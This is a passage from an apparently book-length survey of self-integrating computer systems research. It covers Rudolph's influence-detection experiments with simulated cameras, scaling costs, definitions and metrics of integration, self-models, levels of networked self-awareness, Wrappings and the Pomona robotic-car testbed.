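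At one step a minute, 250,000 steps would take 174 days. The number of steps partly reflects the schedule for reducing random actions, which keep the reward low even if a camera has already learned which actions work best. The share of random actions didn't fall below 10 per cent until about 240,000 steps. A faster schedule might have produced the same reward sooner, or it might have stopped the exploration before the cameras had learned enough.

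In the six-camera scene, pillars blocked some views, so only five pairs of cameras could observe a common area. The researchers let each camera jump directly to any of its 72 positions and set γ to 0, since a camera no longer had to plan a sequence of turns. Separate learners reached an average reward of about 2. When random actions became rare, they settled on the positions that looked best on average, regardless of what the neighbouring cameras were doing. Learners with influence detection reached more than 3, an improvement of over half. Windows of 3,000 and 10,000 samples gave almost identical results.

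In one run by Rudolph and colleagues, the cameras had formed five links after 200,000 steps, and these matched the five pairs. Two links included the neighbour's pan, tilt and zoom, two included pan and tilt, and one included only pan. The cameras had therefore found their partners without a map of the scene, and some had left out settings that would have enlarged the state further.

These are the field's most complete tests, because they cover the whole process from measurement to changed behaviour. But as in the detection tests, the cameras were alike and had aligned goals, so none lost reward when another gained it. No camera joined late or kept its settings from the others. The six-camera scene also lacked a comparison with learners that knew their neighbours from the start, so it shows the benefit of taking neighbours into account better than it shows what is lost by having to detect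 them first.

Another result casts doubt on the last of the five steps, correcting false influences. Rudolph and colleagues measured Camera 2's influence again after adding its settings to Camera 1's state. Detection again got worse as random actions became rarer, and the maximal information coefficient and distance correlation did especially badly. This is probably because Camera 1 now responded to Camera 2, so their settings moved together and the measures were less able to separate their effects. Rudolph used the maximal information coefficient in his final experiments, although he expected the other measures to give equal results. A system that relies on this coefficient may be less able to check an influence once the system has started responding to it.

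### How the costs grow

Adding a neighbour's settings multiplies the number of states. For the simulated cameras, the numbers are as follows.

| Settings added to a camera's own 72 states | Number of states |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| One neighbour's pan | 864 |
| One neighbour's pan and tilt | 2,592 |
| One neighbour's pan, tilt and zoom | 5,184 |
| All settings of two neighbours | 373,248 |
| All settings of the five other cameras | About 139 billion |

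With 72 possible actions in each state, a camera with two fully included neighbours has almost 27 million Q-values to learn, and in 500,000 steps it could try fewer than 2 per cent of them. Detection therefore matters even among cooperative systems that share everything. Including every setting a camera knows about would give it too many Q-values to learn, so it has to find the few settings that affect its reward.

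A better description of the state can also help. In the six-camera scene, a camera could jump to any position and optimised only the next reward, so its current position had little effect on which action was best. Leaving the position out of the state would have reduced the number of Q-values by a factor of 72. Rudolph and colleagues also suggested other learning methods for continuous settings, including XCS-R, which learns rules that each cover a range of states instead of storing a value for each state.

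The number of dependency calculations grows more slowly. If n systems have k setting components each, every system examines k components of each of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)k calculations for one round of estimates. Six cameras with three components each need 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 calculations, and 100 cameras need 29,700. Conditioning adds work because each calculation is then done separately for every group of samples. The work decreases once the systems have added their main influences to their states, since they no longer need to examine those components or any link that would close a circle.

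More calculations also produce more false alarms. In the six-camera scene, 60 of the 90 comparisons involve cameras that cannot affect each other. If each of these 60 had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a round would produce three on average. Adding only the highest-ranked setting after each round limits the effect of these errors, but a large network would need a stricter threshold and therefore more samples.

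Computing time was not the main obstacle in the experiments. A run of 150,000 steps with six cameras took about 1.9 hours on an ordinary desktop processor, including simulation and learning, or less than a twentieth of a second per step. If real cameras took one step a minute, the same run would last 104 days. Faster processors wouldn't shorten this, because the cameras would still have to wait for the rewards.

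Communication follows the same formula. If every system sends its settings separately to every other, each sends (n − 1)k values per step and the whole network sends n(n − 1)k. Six cameras send only 15 values each per step, but a thousand would send almost 3,000 each, or about three million in total. Rudolph and colleagues warned that such traffic could disrupt the messages a system needs for its main job, for instance in a wireless sensor network.

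They proposed several ways to reduce the load:

- A system can examine the others one at a time, in random order or starting with the nearest. This lowers the peak load but takes longer. With 99 neighbours, 3,000 samples each and one sample a minute, a full round lasts 206 days.
- A system can send out its reward instead of its settings, and the recipients calculate how strongly they influence it. One number replaces several, but the sender has to trust the recipients to do the work and return an honest result.
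- A system can start with a cheap measure such as Pearson's correlation and use a more powerful one only if it detects nothing.

In their 2016 paper, Rudolph and colleagues also mentioned work on "fast pre-estimators" that would identify the most likely candidates before the full calculation. Their later article doesn't include one among its methods.

Five years after that paper, Bellman and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that the detection method still required "much faster evaluation" before self-integrating systems could use it. They had selected 82 papers on self-integration from 187 search results, and were surprised that few dealt with learning to improve integration at runtime. They suggested that neighbouring systems exchange information directly, which would reduce traffic and the number of settings each learner has to consider.

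This proposal addresses scale more directly than speed. A camera that exchanges data with only four neighbours has 12 components to examine instead of several thousand, but it still has to wait for enough varied samples from each. The method also requires deciding which systems count as neighbours. Distance is a good first guess for cameras, whose views overlap only if they are close together, but a poor one for the fish farm in Rudolph's earlier example, which is harmed by a factory several kilometres upstream.

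## What self-integration means and how it is measured

In 2018 Bellman and colleagues defined a system's neighbours as those with a relevant or possible impact on it, which would include the factory upstream of the fish farm. They conceded that identifying these neighbours is often "formally undecideable". The definition is also circular for the railway's camera, which needs a list of candidates before it can measure which of them affect it. They therefore suggested starting simply, with each system broadcasting a request and keeping a local list of those that reply. The field calls what has to happen next self-integration.

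### Linking and configuring

In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues defined self-integration as an "ongoing autonomous process for linking" computing systems, devices and software applications so that they accomplish system goals. There may be many of these components, and they may differ widely. The links can be physical, like a cable between two cameras, or functional, like an agreement to share pan angles. The process never finishes, because the systems, their goals and their surroundings keep changing. Each system can do the work for itself, a central unit can do it for all of them, or the two can share it.

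Self-integration involves two tasks. One is to recognise connections between systems, turn them into purposeful interaction and test the result. The other is to configure the linked systems for the current job. Bellman and colleagues see a strong overlap with self-organisation because linking builds a structure and configuring produces behaviour.

The simulated cameras recognised connections and learned configurations, but they didn't have to turn a connection into purposeful interaction, because they shared their settings and goals from the start. The railway, however, would have to ask the shop to announce its camera's direction, give it a reason to agree, and test whether the announcements match where the camera points.

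The initiative's name also includes the word "self-improving", so the process needs what the review calls a creative component. This component invents a solution when none is available and gets better at choosing among known ones. The process also needs a utility function to tell improvements from other changes, and this function may have several conflicting parts.

### Integration and interoperation

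Suppose the railway's camera and the shop's camera use the same message format, and each can read the other's reports of where a passenger is heading. They interoperate, because they can work together while treating each other more or less as black boxes. They become integrated once the railway's camera stops watching the west doors because the shop's camera covers them. Bellman and colleagues distinguish integration by its interlocking dependencies and shared internal capabilities. A practical test is to remove the shop's camera and see whether the railway's camera carries on much as before, which indicates interoperation, or leaves the west doors unwatched until it adjusts, which indicates integration.

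A system that integrates therefore gives up some of the independence that Maier required of the parts of a system of systems. Integration also requires knowledge of how well the systems fit together, and in 2018 Bellman and colleagues described two ways for a newcomer and a running system to establish this. In the white-box approach, each can inspect the other's interfaces, and perhaps even its source code. In the black-box approach, one of them doesn't share this information, so the other has to find out by other means, such as cautious experiment.

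The two papers are not fully consistent. If integration requires shared internal capabilities, as the 2021 wording suggests, a system that faces a black box can only interoperate with it, and the railway and the shop will probably never integrate. Interoperation and integration are better treated as differing in degree, according to how far each system's decisions rely on the other. The meaning of "integration" is vague in information systems too. Frank, in *Integration*, observed that researchers in that field had done little to develop a conception of the term, although integrating software is a core activity of most development projects.

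### When the coupling is an accident

The review distinguishes explicit integration, or collaboration, which somebody intends, from implicit integration, which arises through a shared environment. Implicit integration includes competition and hazards, but also unintended cooperation, as when the shop's lamps light a dark corner by the ticket machines and improve the railway's pictures. Bellman and colleagues add an "attack"-oriented kind, in which somebody deliberately introduces a system to lower another's utility and push it out of its current partnerships.

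It makes sense to group all these cases because the railway's camera has to detect and respond to interference from the lamps whether it is accidental or malicious. An accident can also develop into an arrangement. But it would be odd to call the accident itself "integration", because a camera that the lamps blind completely would then be more strongly integrated than one they barely affect. The prefix "self-" would also be unjustified, since neither camera would have linked anything.

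The dazzle is more clearly described as a coupling, and as integration once at least one system deliberately manages or uses it. The railway's camera can do this alone, without the shop's agreement, by observing where the lamps point and planning around them. *Runtime Self-Integration as Key Challenge for Mastering Interwoven Systems* deals with how systems that "were initially not meant to interact" can "co-exist". Coexistence is the more realistic aim when the owners share no purpose.

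### Joining a moving caravan

For systems that are meant to link up, Bellman and colleagues took three principles from biology: viability, improvement and currency (being up to date). In their five examples, a newcomer might join a game, a search, a research project, a surveillance system or a caravan of vehicles. They considered the caravan much more dangerous than a game, because it presumably moves heavy loads fairly fast. The first and last vehicles set the pace and clear the road, and a supervisor may manage who enters and leaves. The caravan has to open a gap and make sure the newcomer can accelerate into it. Everyone also needs "failouts", which are plans for flat tyres, obstacles and hail.

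The caravan suits the review's principles well, although the review doesn't apply them to it. Suppose lorries drive at 80 km/h with gaps of 15 metres, and a 16-metre lorry joins in the middle. It needs 15 + 16 + 15 = 46 metres, so the lorries behind have to fall back 31 metres. If they slow to 75 km/h, this takes about 22 seconds.

Viability means that every system always keeps a vital level of functioning, whatever compromises the systems make. A lorry with weak brakes can compromise by waiting or driving more slowly, but not by following at 5 metres. The limit also protects the other partners, so the caravan may not brake so hard that loads shift, even if this would open the place faster.

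Under the principle of improvement, each system keeps trying to better its position over several time spans at once and includes its intentions in the negotiation. For example, the newcomer might take a place at the back now and announce that it would like to move to the middle later, where it saves more fuel, so that the others can plan for the move.

Currency means that a system bases its plans on its present state, abilities and surroundings. For example, if hail begins when the place in the caravan is only half open, the newcomer gives up the manoeuvre and looks for another caravan. Living things readily drop goals and switch partners in this way, and Bellman and colleagues want technical systems to do the same.

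Viability clearly has priority over the other two, but currency can undermine cooperation. If the newcomer drops out after the lorries behind have slowed down, those lorries have lost time for nothing and may refuse the next request. The principles don't require a system to keep a promise or give notice. This may be because the muscles and nerves of one animal survive or die together, while lorries from different firms don't. Bellman and colleagues wrote that such principles help only marginally unless developers can turn them into methods.

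### Stable states

When one company owns all the systems, they can improve towards a state the company wants. The railway's own five cameras, for example, can improve towards recording as many different passengers as possible. According to the review, competing systems have no such desired state "in the ABSOLUTE". They can only reach a stable state, in which no system can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

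Suppose one arrangement gives the railway's camera a reward of 30 and the shop's camera 10, while another gives each camera 20. Both total 40, but the totals are meaningless because one reward counts passengers and the other might measure the brightness of pictures. Any overall ranking depends on the weight given to each owner's goal, and nobody has the authority to set these weights.

Competing systems may not reach a stable state. In the earlier chase, the railway's camera does better watching whichever place the lamps aren't facing, and the lamps follow it, so no pair of fixed directions is stable. The two can balance only if each divides its time between the places. If the lamps faced the doors in a random 7 of every 11 minutes and the machines in the other 4, the railway's camera would average (7 × 10 + 4 × 40) ÷ 11 = 20.9 at the doors and (7 × 30 + 4 × 5) ÷ 11 = 20.9 at the machines,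 so it couldn't gain by preferring either place.

The review's contrast is too sharp in one respect, though, because both owners can agree without a common scale that an arrangement is better if it gives each of them more than they have now. Such an arrangement is hard to find. Bellman and colleagues describe all runtime integration as "self-centred", because each system makes its trade-offs from its own partial view. A third party might find a better arrangement, although it too would lack full information and control. They expect no runtime method to match engineers who can spend months studying trade-offs in advance, and they suggest keeping people involved where systems are critical.

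### Leaving a partnership

A system sometimes does better by leaving its partners, which the review calls disintegration. Suppose a lorry in the caravan has 300 km to go and saves 5 euros of fuel per 100 km by driving close behind another, or 15 euros over the rest of the trip. The caravan then slows from 80 to 70 km/h because one member has engine trouble. The rest of the trip now takes 32 minutes longer, which costs about 21 euros if an hour of the lorry's time is worth 40 euros. The lorry would gain about 6 euros by leaving, so it should leave unless the manoeuvre would cost more than that.

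A system may also leave to stop a failure from spreading. If every lorry copies the braking of the one in front, a single faulty sensor can stop the whole caravan. A lorry that goes back to relying on its own radar no longer passes the error on.

Bellman and colleagues cited evidence for such benefits from studies of network dismantling and from industrial settings, but in 2021 they knew of no SISSY research on disintegration. The rule for merging states in the camera experiments came closest, because it lets a camera disregard a neighbour that turns out not to matter. But the rule only corrects mistaken links and includes no test of whether a real link is still worth keeping.

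Engineers outside the initiative have studied how the remaining systems can adapt when one leaves. *ESI's Adaptive runtime re-configuration*, from a Dutch research centre for systems engineering, describes systems that drop out for maintenance or because their priorities change. The others have to compensate for the loss and rearrange their operations and communication while staying fully operational. A system would still need a rule for when to leave.

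Such a rule could be simple for explicit links, but it doesn't help with implicit ones. The railway's camera can stop reading the shop's messages at any time, but the lamps will keep dazzling it. A rule to leave whenever the reward falls would also be easy to exploit, because an attacker could break up a partnership by disturbing one member for a while.

### Measuring the integration status

To decide whether to stay, a system has to determine its integration status, meaning how well it currently fits into the larger whole. In 2018 Bellman and colleagues wanted every subsystem to assess its own status, because incomplete integration can make the whole behave wrongly. They said integration has to guarantee that each system still performs its priority functions well enough (although it may agree to underperform for a set time), comes to no harm, and can gain something from the others.

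A camera can check the performance of its functions by comparing its reward with a minimum. The other two guarantees are harder to check. Harm to a partner doesn't show up in a camera's own reward, so the partner has to report it. Measuring a gain requires an estimate of the reward the camera would have received without its partner. Suppose the railway's camera received a reward of 25 alone and now receives 35 using the shop's messages. Part of the increase may come from a larger crowd. The camera could measure the messages' effect by ignoring them in a random tenth of the minutes. If the true gain is 10, this would lower its reward by an average of one point per minute.

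Bellman and colleagues had suggested a more concrete indicator in 2014, the length of message queues. If a camera receives 12 requests a minute and can answer only 10, 60 requests are waiting after half an hour, and the systems should look for another way to divide the work. That search takes some spare capacity, and Bellman and colleagues argued that systems at full load "cannot be interwoven" because they handle only their own work. Queue length is easy to measure, but it can't reveal a disturbance that involves no messages, such as the light from the shop's lamps.

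In *Autonomous Self-Integration in Interwoven Systems* (2015), Hähner, von Mammen and Tomforde wanted a system to consider the reliability of its partners, the availability of resources and redundancy against outages, as well as its performance. Christian Gruhl, Sven Tomforde and Bernhard Sick later devoted a paper to measuring integration, *Aspects of Measuring and Evaluating the Integration Status of a (Sub-)System at Runtime*, which the University of Kassel's page *Dr. Christian Gruhl* lists under the 2018 SISSY workshop. The 2021 review cites it for the point that integration status usually depends on several criteria, which can conflict.

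The four criteria from 2015 are enough to produce such a conflict. Suppose the coffee kiosk also installs a camera, and the railway's camera can cooperate with the shop's, the kiosk's or both (all figures are invented).

| Partner | Reward per minute | Minutes with all messages on time | Spare computing capacity | Reward if a partner fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's camera | 35 | 90% | 50% | 25 |
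| Kiosk's camera | 30 | 99% | 50% | 25 |
| Both | 38 | 89% | 10% | 30 |

No option is best in every column. A common way to combine such figures is to rescale each column so that its worst value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1, and then average the results. With equal weights, the kiosk's camera scores 0.5, the shop's camera 0.43, and the combination of both 0.5. If reward counts twice as much as each of the other criteria, the combination wins with 0.6. If punctual messages count double, the kiosk's camera wins with 0.6. If only reward and spare capacity count, the shop's camera wins with 0.81, against 0.5 for each of the others. A single number for integration status therefore depends heavily on the chosen weights, which cannot be measured.

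Setting minimum values is more robust and fits the principle of viability. If the railway requires at least 20 per cent spare capacity, it rules out the combination and can choose the shop's camera, which has the higher reward of the remaining two options. Its engineers still have to justify the 20 per cent, but they can do so by examining how much capacity the camera needs in an emergency, which is easier than explaining why punctuality should count exactly twice as much as redundancy.

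Later work has mostly measured properties related to self-integration. *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, by Tomforde, Kantert and Sick, uses the systems' communication patterns and divergence measures, which express how much two probability distributions differ. *A Measurement Framework for the Assessment of Self-Adaptation and Self-Organisation in Systems* (Goller, 2024) calculates several metrics, including stability, variability and coherence, from changes in configurations. Goller applied them to flocks, smart cameras, road networks and maritime traffic to spot unusual adaptation that might puzzle a user. Such metrics show how much a system changes but not whether the changes are useful, so a camera that turns needlessly could score the same as one that turns for good reason.

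Outside auditors could also assess the status. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of integration audits in AI, distinguishes audits of the components within one system, of a system in its environment, and of two or more AI systems together. Its example of the last is a commercial language model whose summaries of patient records feed into another system that predicts clinical risk. An auditor with access to both systems could measure harm on either side, which neither system can do alone. The auditor knows where to look because somebody built that connection on purpose. In the station concourse, an auditor would first have to discover that the lamps and the railway's camera are connected.

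### What the 2021 review counted

Bellman and colleagues searched ten conferences, workshops and journals for studies from 2000 onwards that matched "integration" together with "software", "application" or "system". They selected 82 of the 187 results. Selected papers had to deal with integration behaviour among several agents, at least one of which adapted its integration status at runtime. Only 100 of the 187 results met the runtime adaptation condition, so the search also returned many papers on other subjects.

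The initiative's own workshop supplied 31 of the 82 selected papers, or 38 per cent. The reviewers kept 58 per cent of the workshop papers that matched the search and 38 per cent of the matching papers from elsewhere. A workshop on self-integration should contain more papers on that subject, so the higher rate is not a sign of favouritism, but the review is another case of the community assessing its own work.

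They deliberately left out near-synonyms such as self-assembly, dynamic composition and self-coordination, along with most of software engineering, multi-agent systems and machine learning, because they wanted work directly about self-integration. But this excludes researchers who tackle the same problem under another name. Kephart's team, for instance, described its experiment with the two IBM managers as coordination.

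The search also seems to have missed papers that do use the word. The review reports no matches from the main conference on self-adaptive and self-organising systems, and suggests that such papers went to the workshops instead. Yet *Goal-oriented Holonics for Complex System (Self-)Integration*, which has both "system" and "integration" in its title, appeared at the 2016 conference, and Bellman and colleagues had cited it in 2018. Ada Diaconescu and Sven Tomforde helped write that paper and also worked on the review.

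The review found that surprisingly few papers dealt with learning. These limits make that its least reliable finding, because the review excluded the fields where most research on learning among many agents is done. Bellman and colleagues recommended methods from that research for self-integrating systems.

The findings on metrics are more convincing, since anyone who had measured integration status would probably have used the word "metric". Most of the studies relied on qualitative assessment. Metrics were rare in a chart of how often two topics appear in the same paper, and were only loosely connected to the other topics. The review called for benchmarks, with baselines and use cases for checking any proposed metric.

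Testbeds existed for drones, smart grids and systems that combine computers with machinery, but most served only one domain. The review found no general testbed in which developers could take a self-integrating system from simulation to live operation. Without such a testbed, it is hard to compare a method that works for cameras with one that works for power plants.

Bellman and colleagues asked for learning methods that can share knowledge between systems that learn differently and pursue several conflicting goals at once. They also warned that every change in integration status can abruptly reshape the fitness landscapes of the systems it affects. If the shop switches off its camera after a year, much of what the railway's camera has learned about working with it immediately becomes useless.

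## How a system models itself and unfamiliar partners

The railway's camera would lose less when a partner leaves if it stored what it knows about itself separately from what it knows about that partner. The Q-values in the earlier experiments mix the two, since each estimates the reward for a turn made next to a particular neighbour. A self-model is a description of itself that a system stores, uses and corrects. Most of it stays valid when a partner leaves. For example, the speed of the camera's motors doesn't change when the shop's camera is gone.

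### What a self-model has to contain

Anyone who integrates systems needs to know what each one can do, where it is weak, how well it performs and how to use it. Engineers normally keep this knowledge in data sheets and test records, and the finished product contains little of it. In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues called it the "integration scaffolding" and wanted systems to retain it, so that they can integrate again at runtime. For the railway's camera, it could include these entries (all invented):

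| Part of the self-model | Entry for the railway's camera |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Turns 30 degrees a second and can follow 40 people at once |
| Limits | Loses people when the picture is too bright |
| Minimum needs | 20 per cent spare computing capacity and a view of the emergency exit once a minute |
| Current state | Faces the west doors, with a zoom motor that has run slowly since Tuesday |
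| Gaps in knowledge | No records for crowds of more than 500 |

A system's minimum needs matter when a partner asks for a concession. Bellman and colleagues wanted the self-model to record which settings and behaviours a system may compromise and which it has to protect. If the shop asks the railway's camera not to film its window at lunchtime, the camera can check the request against its self-model and agree, but it would have to refuse a request to stop watching the emergency exit.

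In 2018 Bellman and colleagues described knowledge gaps as situations that a system's knowledge covers poorly or not at all. To find them, the camera has to store how many measurements support each estimate, since an average reward of 30 could come from two minutes of measurements or two thousand. It can fill a gap by experimenting, by asking another system or a person, or by interpolating (estimating a missing value from neighbouring ones). If the reward is 30 at a pan of 60 degrees and 34 at 120 degrees, interpolation gives 32 at 90 degrees. But a pillar may block the view at 90 degrees and reduce the actual reward to 2, so the camera should treat the estimate as a guess until it has tried that angle.

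### Reaction, adaptation, reflection and collaboration

A self-model is useful only if some part of the system acts on it. *Know thyself* (Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues, 2014) proposes a four-layer design for this purpose. Each layer has its own store of knowledge and its own observer and controller, as in the basic loop of organic computing.

- The reaction layer does the ordinary work, under real-time constraints if necessary. It recognises a dense crowd at the west doors and turns the camera there.
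- The adaptation layer deals with situations whose general kind the designers foresaw but whose timing they couldn't predict. When the coffee kiosk blocks the view, this layer changes the rules that the reaction layer uses.
- The reflection layer weighs the likely gain from changing the lower layers against the risk, and it can set new goals. If the adaptation layer has rewritten the same rule every evening for a month, the reflection layer might introduce a separate rule for evenings.
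- The collaboration layer communicates with other systems and with people. It keeps a model of what each of them knows, so that it can ask the shop's camera, for instance, how many people are standing behind the pillar.

Adaptation and reflection differ in much the same way as two kinds of human learning that Argyris and Schön distinguished. In an inner loop, people correct errors with the methods they already have, while in an outer loop they change the methods or even the objectives.

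Tomforde and colleagues conceded that self-reflection can worsen performance in individual cases. They required a statistically significant average improvement over the long term and allowed no exceptions to hard limits such as safety. This is a clear standard for a test, but the paper presents a concept and its possible uses and reports no experiment with the complete design.

A system also needs to know how certain its models are, as one of those uses shows. Suppose 100 cars leave one junction and only 94 arrive at the next. The junction controllers could infer that there are parking spaces along the road, but an accident that holds up traffic would produce the same numbers. The controllers would overlook the accident if they stored "parking" as a fact. Storing it as a likely explanation would let them look for further evidence, such as cars that reappear an hour later.

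Another use is simulating natural processes, for which the researchers proposed a method of keeping models up to date. They had implemented parts of it for gene signalling and blood clotting. The program replaces a group of simulated agents with a simpler summary of their behaviour. From time to time it releases the agents again and checks whether the summary still matches what they do. It discards the summary if it doesn't match, and otherwise waits longer before the next check. The railway's camera could test its model of the shop's camera in the same way, but as the intervals grew, changes could go unnoticed for longer. If repeated doubling had stretched the interval from one day to 32, the shop could install new lamps and the railway's model could be wrong for a month before the next check.

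*Know thyselves* (Hähner, von Mammen and colleagues, 2016) extended the concept of self-reflection from individual systems to collectives. The 2014 design already allowed for systems that cannot communicate and that affect one another only through their environment, like the two cameras. The collaboration layer then has to build its model of the partner from observations.

### Five levels of networked self-awareness

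Such a model can be crude or detailed. Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, distinguished five levels of awareness, where "aware" means only that a system has certain information and can use it. They adapted these levels from a scheme for single systems that goes back to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Gill (2018) summarises the technical version of that scheme in *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems*. In it, a system can have information about events that affect it, its interactions, its past and likely future, its goals, and its own awareness. In the networked version, the system also models these things for others.

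| Level | What the system models | Example in the station concourse | Does influence detection supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Events in its surroundings that affect it, possibly from an unknown source | The railway's camera registers that glare lowers its reward | Partly, for settings that other systems report |
| Interaction | How interactions among others affect it, and how it affects them | The kiosk's light attracts the shop's camera, whose lamps then stop dazzling the railway's camera | Partly, by identifying the settings that matter |
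| Time | When events happen and in what order | The shop's lamps brighten two minutes after a train arrives | Partly, by measuring the delay of an effect |
| Goal | What others are trying to achieve | The shop's camera turns to bright places to get better pictures | No |
| Meta-self-awareness | Which levels it and others have reached, and whether they are worth their cost | The railway's camera stops modelling the shop's goals at night to save computing capacity | No |

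According to *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (2014), a system that is only stimulus-aware can't identify the source of a stimulus. Influence detection goes further by attributing a change in reward to a particular setting of a particular system, but it is also narrower because it misses any source that doesn't report its settings. Novelty detection could cover some of these cases. Bellman and colleagues describe a method by Gruhl and others that flags observations where few or none were expected. The railway could use it to detect that today's pictures are unusual, but not to find out why.

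At the interaction level, influence detection finds the ends of a chain of influence but not the links between them. In the table's example, both the kiosk's light and the shop camera's direction would show a dependency with the railway camera's reward, but the two values would not show that the light works by attracting the shop's camera. A system at the most advanced stage of this level could use the whole chain and ask the kiosk to switch on its light whenever the lamps dazzle. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (2020) also requires an interaction-aware system to have information about the role of its own actions. The railway's camera can measure its effect on the shop only if the shop shares its reward.

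Goals are harder to infer, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. The shop's camera may turn to bright places to get better pictures, or because customers gather there. The 2021 review stated that nobody had yet studied how to infer specific goals from records of actions. That may be true of the self-integration literature, but researchers in machine learning, a field the review excluded, had worked on the problem for two decades under the name of inverse reinforcement learning.

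A system that misjudges causes can also develop what the literature calls superstition. Esterle and Brown give the example of an infant who kicks and screams, is fed, and connects the kicking with the food. The railway's camera might turn left just as the shop happens to switch off its lamps, and then turn left whenever the picture is too bright. Repeating the turn at random times would reveal the error.

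Esterle and Brown ran no experiments for their position paper and based their order of development on logic rather than observation. They accept that systems can organise themselves without self-awareness, as fields of sunflowers do when they turn with the sun, but they expect it to help when situations change quickly and systems have to find partners at runtime. That is plausible, but the models take memory and processing time, which small devices are short of, so a camera that uses half its capacity to model its neighbours may react later than one that doesn't.

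### Wrappings

To find help for a task, a system needs descriptions of abilities that a program can search. Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman developed an approach called Wrappings for this. A wrapping is an explicit description of a resource, such as a program, sensor, device or data source. If the railway's camera needs to count the people at the ticket machines, for example, the process runs as follows.

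1. Describe. The developers record what each resource can do and under what conditions. One program counts faces accurately but fails in glare. Another counts moving shapes and tolerates glare but is less accurate. The shop's camera can also supply a count, in its own format.
2. Pose the problem. The camera's software asks for the number of people at the machines, without naming a program that should count them.
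3. Select. A selection process compares the request and the current conditions with the descriptions. Because the lamps are dazzling the camera, it rejects the face counter.
4. Combine. If the moving shapes give too rough a figure, the process can pair the shop camera's count with a program that converts its format.
5. Apply. The system runs the chosen resources and receives the count.

In a conventional program, the software would call the face counter directly and get a wrong number. Wrappings separate the problem from its solution, so developers can replace a resource at any time without changing the software that poses the problem. The approach treats everything as a resource, including the selection process. The system can therefore examine and replace the way it makes its own choices, which makes Wrappings suitable for reflection.

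The weakness is in the first step. If the developers of the face counter described it as working indoors without considering dazzling lamps, the selection process could still choose it for a room with such lamps. A system could correct the description from experience, but only if the description language has a term for glare.

Landauer and Bellman's approach was put to use in CARS, a testbed of robotic cars at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona.

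The cars had different properties, and their software started without data on those properties, so each car had to learn a self-model. The cars then assessed strategies for reaching a goal under constraints such as low energy consumption or the best use of their sensors. These constraints could conflict and could change during a run.

Several processes that each optimise something can easily work against one another. Bellman and Landauer therefore connected them in a "reflective web", in which some processes monitor and adjust others. According to Tomforde and colleagues, the test showed that reflection could handle conflicting objectives. But people had to organise the web by hand for every application, so the cars had little autonomy in the task that self-integration is supposed to automate. The summary gives no performance figures, so it supports feasibility but not an advantage over a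 simpler controller. In 2021 Bellman and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested Wrappings in several small testbeds, but that proof of robustness and of use at a large scale was still missing.

### Getting to know an unfamiliar partner

Many existing systems have no self-model and will never get one from their makers. For these systems, Bellman and Landauer proposed the Brain Patch, a service that assigns a software agent to each system that joins. The agent communicates with that system, observes it and experiments with it, then matches its abilities to the larger system's current needs. Suppose the station has ticket barriers from the 1990s that run on a timer. Without new software for the barriers, an agent could find out that they let through 30 people a minute and close at eleven, and send the cameras the times when a queue is likely.

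The matching step assumes that someone can state the larger system's needs. The railway has a list of needs for its own equipment, but no such list exists for the railway and the shop together. When the systems have separate owners, a Brain Patch could still describe each side to the other and mediate, provided both sides accept whoever runs it.

In active experimentation, unlike ordinary exploration, a system tries something to answer a particular question. In an example from the 2021 review, neighbouring cameras all look at an object lit by an artificial flash to work out how their views fit together. The railway could ask the shop to switch its lamps on for 20 minutes and off for another 20, in random order. Suppose the average reward is 20 with the lamps on and 35 with them off, and otherwise varies by about 10 points from minute to minute. Chance would typically shift the difference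 between the two averages by about 3 points, so a difference of 15 is convincing. The test takes 40 minutes, compared with 50 hours for a window of 3,000 samples. But it can settle only one question, and the railway has to suspect the lamps beforehand and get the shop's consent.

Because experiments can do damage, Bellman and colleagues suggested "integration playgrounds", protected spaces where systems try out new configurations and study one another. The concourse after the last train could serve as one. A night test there would show whether the lamps dazzle the camera, but not how the two cameras behave in a rush-hour crowd. It would also show only how a partner acts during the test, which is a problem if the partner would benefit from appearing more cooperative than it is.

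### The wind at Pomona

At Pomona, the robotic cars also had to track a ball, and their algorithms sometimes did well and sometimes badly for no apparent reason. The developers eventually discovered that wind was moving the light ball. The cars had many sensors, but nobody had set any of them to detect wind. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a model can be used to explain errors only in terms of the quantities it includes.

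Bellman and colleagues asked what the cars would need in order to show that their results were inconsistent, and then to name and describe the unknown factor over days of experiments. The cars could have begun without the word "wind". Suppose the tracking error is 5 centimetres in most runs and 40 in others, although speed, distance and battery level are the same. The software could label the bad runs X and look for what else they have in common. If the ball always drifts the same way in these runs, whichever car is tracking it, the cause probably lies outside the cars. If X never occurs indoors, that rules out more causes.

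The review's roadmap begins at about this point, with vocabularies that engineers fix in advance. These still let a system give arbitrary names to gaps and new patterns, but a name doesn't explain what it labels. One car might use X for both wind and a slope in the ground, and another might use X for something else, so the cars would also need a way to compare their terms.

### From adjusting parameters to developing new behaviour

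New terms are one part of a larger aim that Bellman and colleagues called "true developmental processes". The most successful adaptive systems so far adjust known parameters to known goals in fairly familiar surroundings. A developing system would produce new behaviours and new uses for its parts, such as a way for helicopters and cars to search an area together. The roadmap sets out four landmarks:

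1. Methods generate new combinations of components from different systems and examine them.
2. A directed search looks for configurations that fill a specific need or gap.
3. Generative processes keep producing new combinations, while maintenance processes delete harmful ones and promote promising ones.
4. Balancing processes limit this growth so that it preserves solutions that already work.

Systems need to select which combinations of components to try because testing them all would take too long. If the railway's camera and the shop's camera have ten components each, there are 2²⁰, or over a million, ways to choose which of the 20 to use. Trying each for one minute would take two years. Esterle and Brown also pointed out that when a system combines two skills and does better, it may not be able to determine which of them helped, or whether something else in the environment did.

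Development also conflicts with ordinary engineering practice. Organs shape one another as they grow together, whereas engineers make components independent so that they can reuse them. Bellman and colleagues asked whether systems could gain some of the benefits of development without becoming unmanageable, but left the question open.

### Why the review speaks of consciousness

The 2021 review uses "consciousness" as a label for a group of technical functions: self-awareness, a system's analysis of its own past, and awareness of others. It defines the category as learning mechanisms that don't directly concern integration decisions, and includes it because self-integrating systems need to understand themselves and their surroundings. The review's simplest example is a software agent with a built-in utility function. Esterle and Brown's simplest example is a system that keeps track of its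 battery level.

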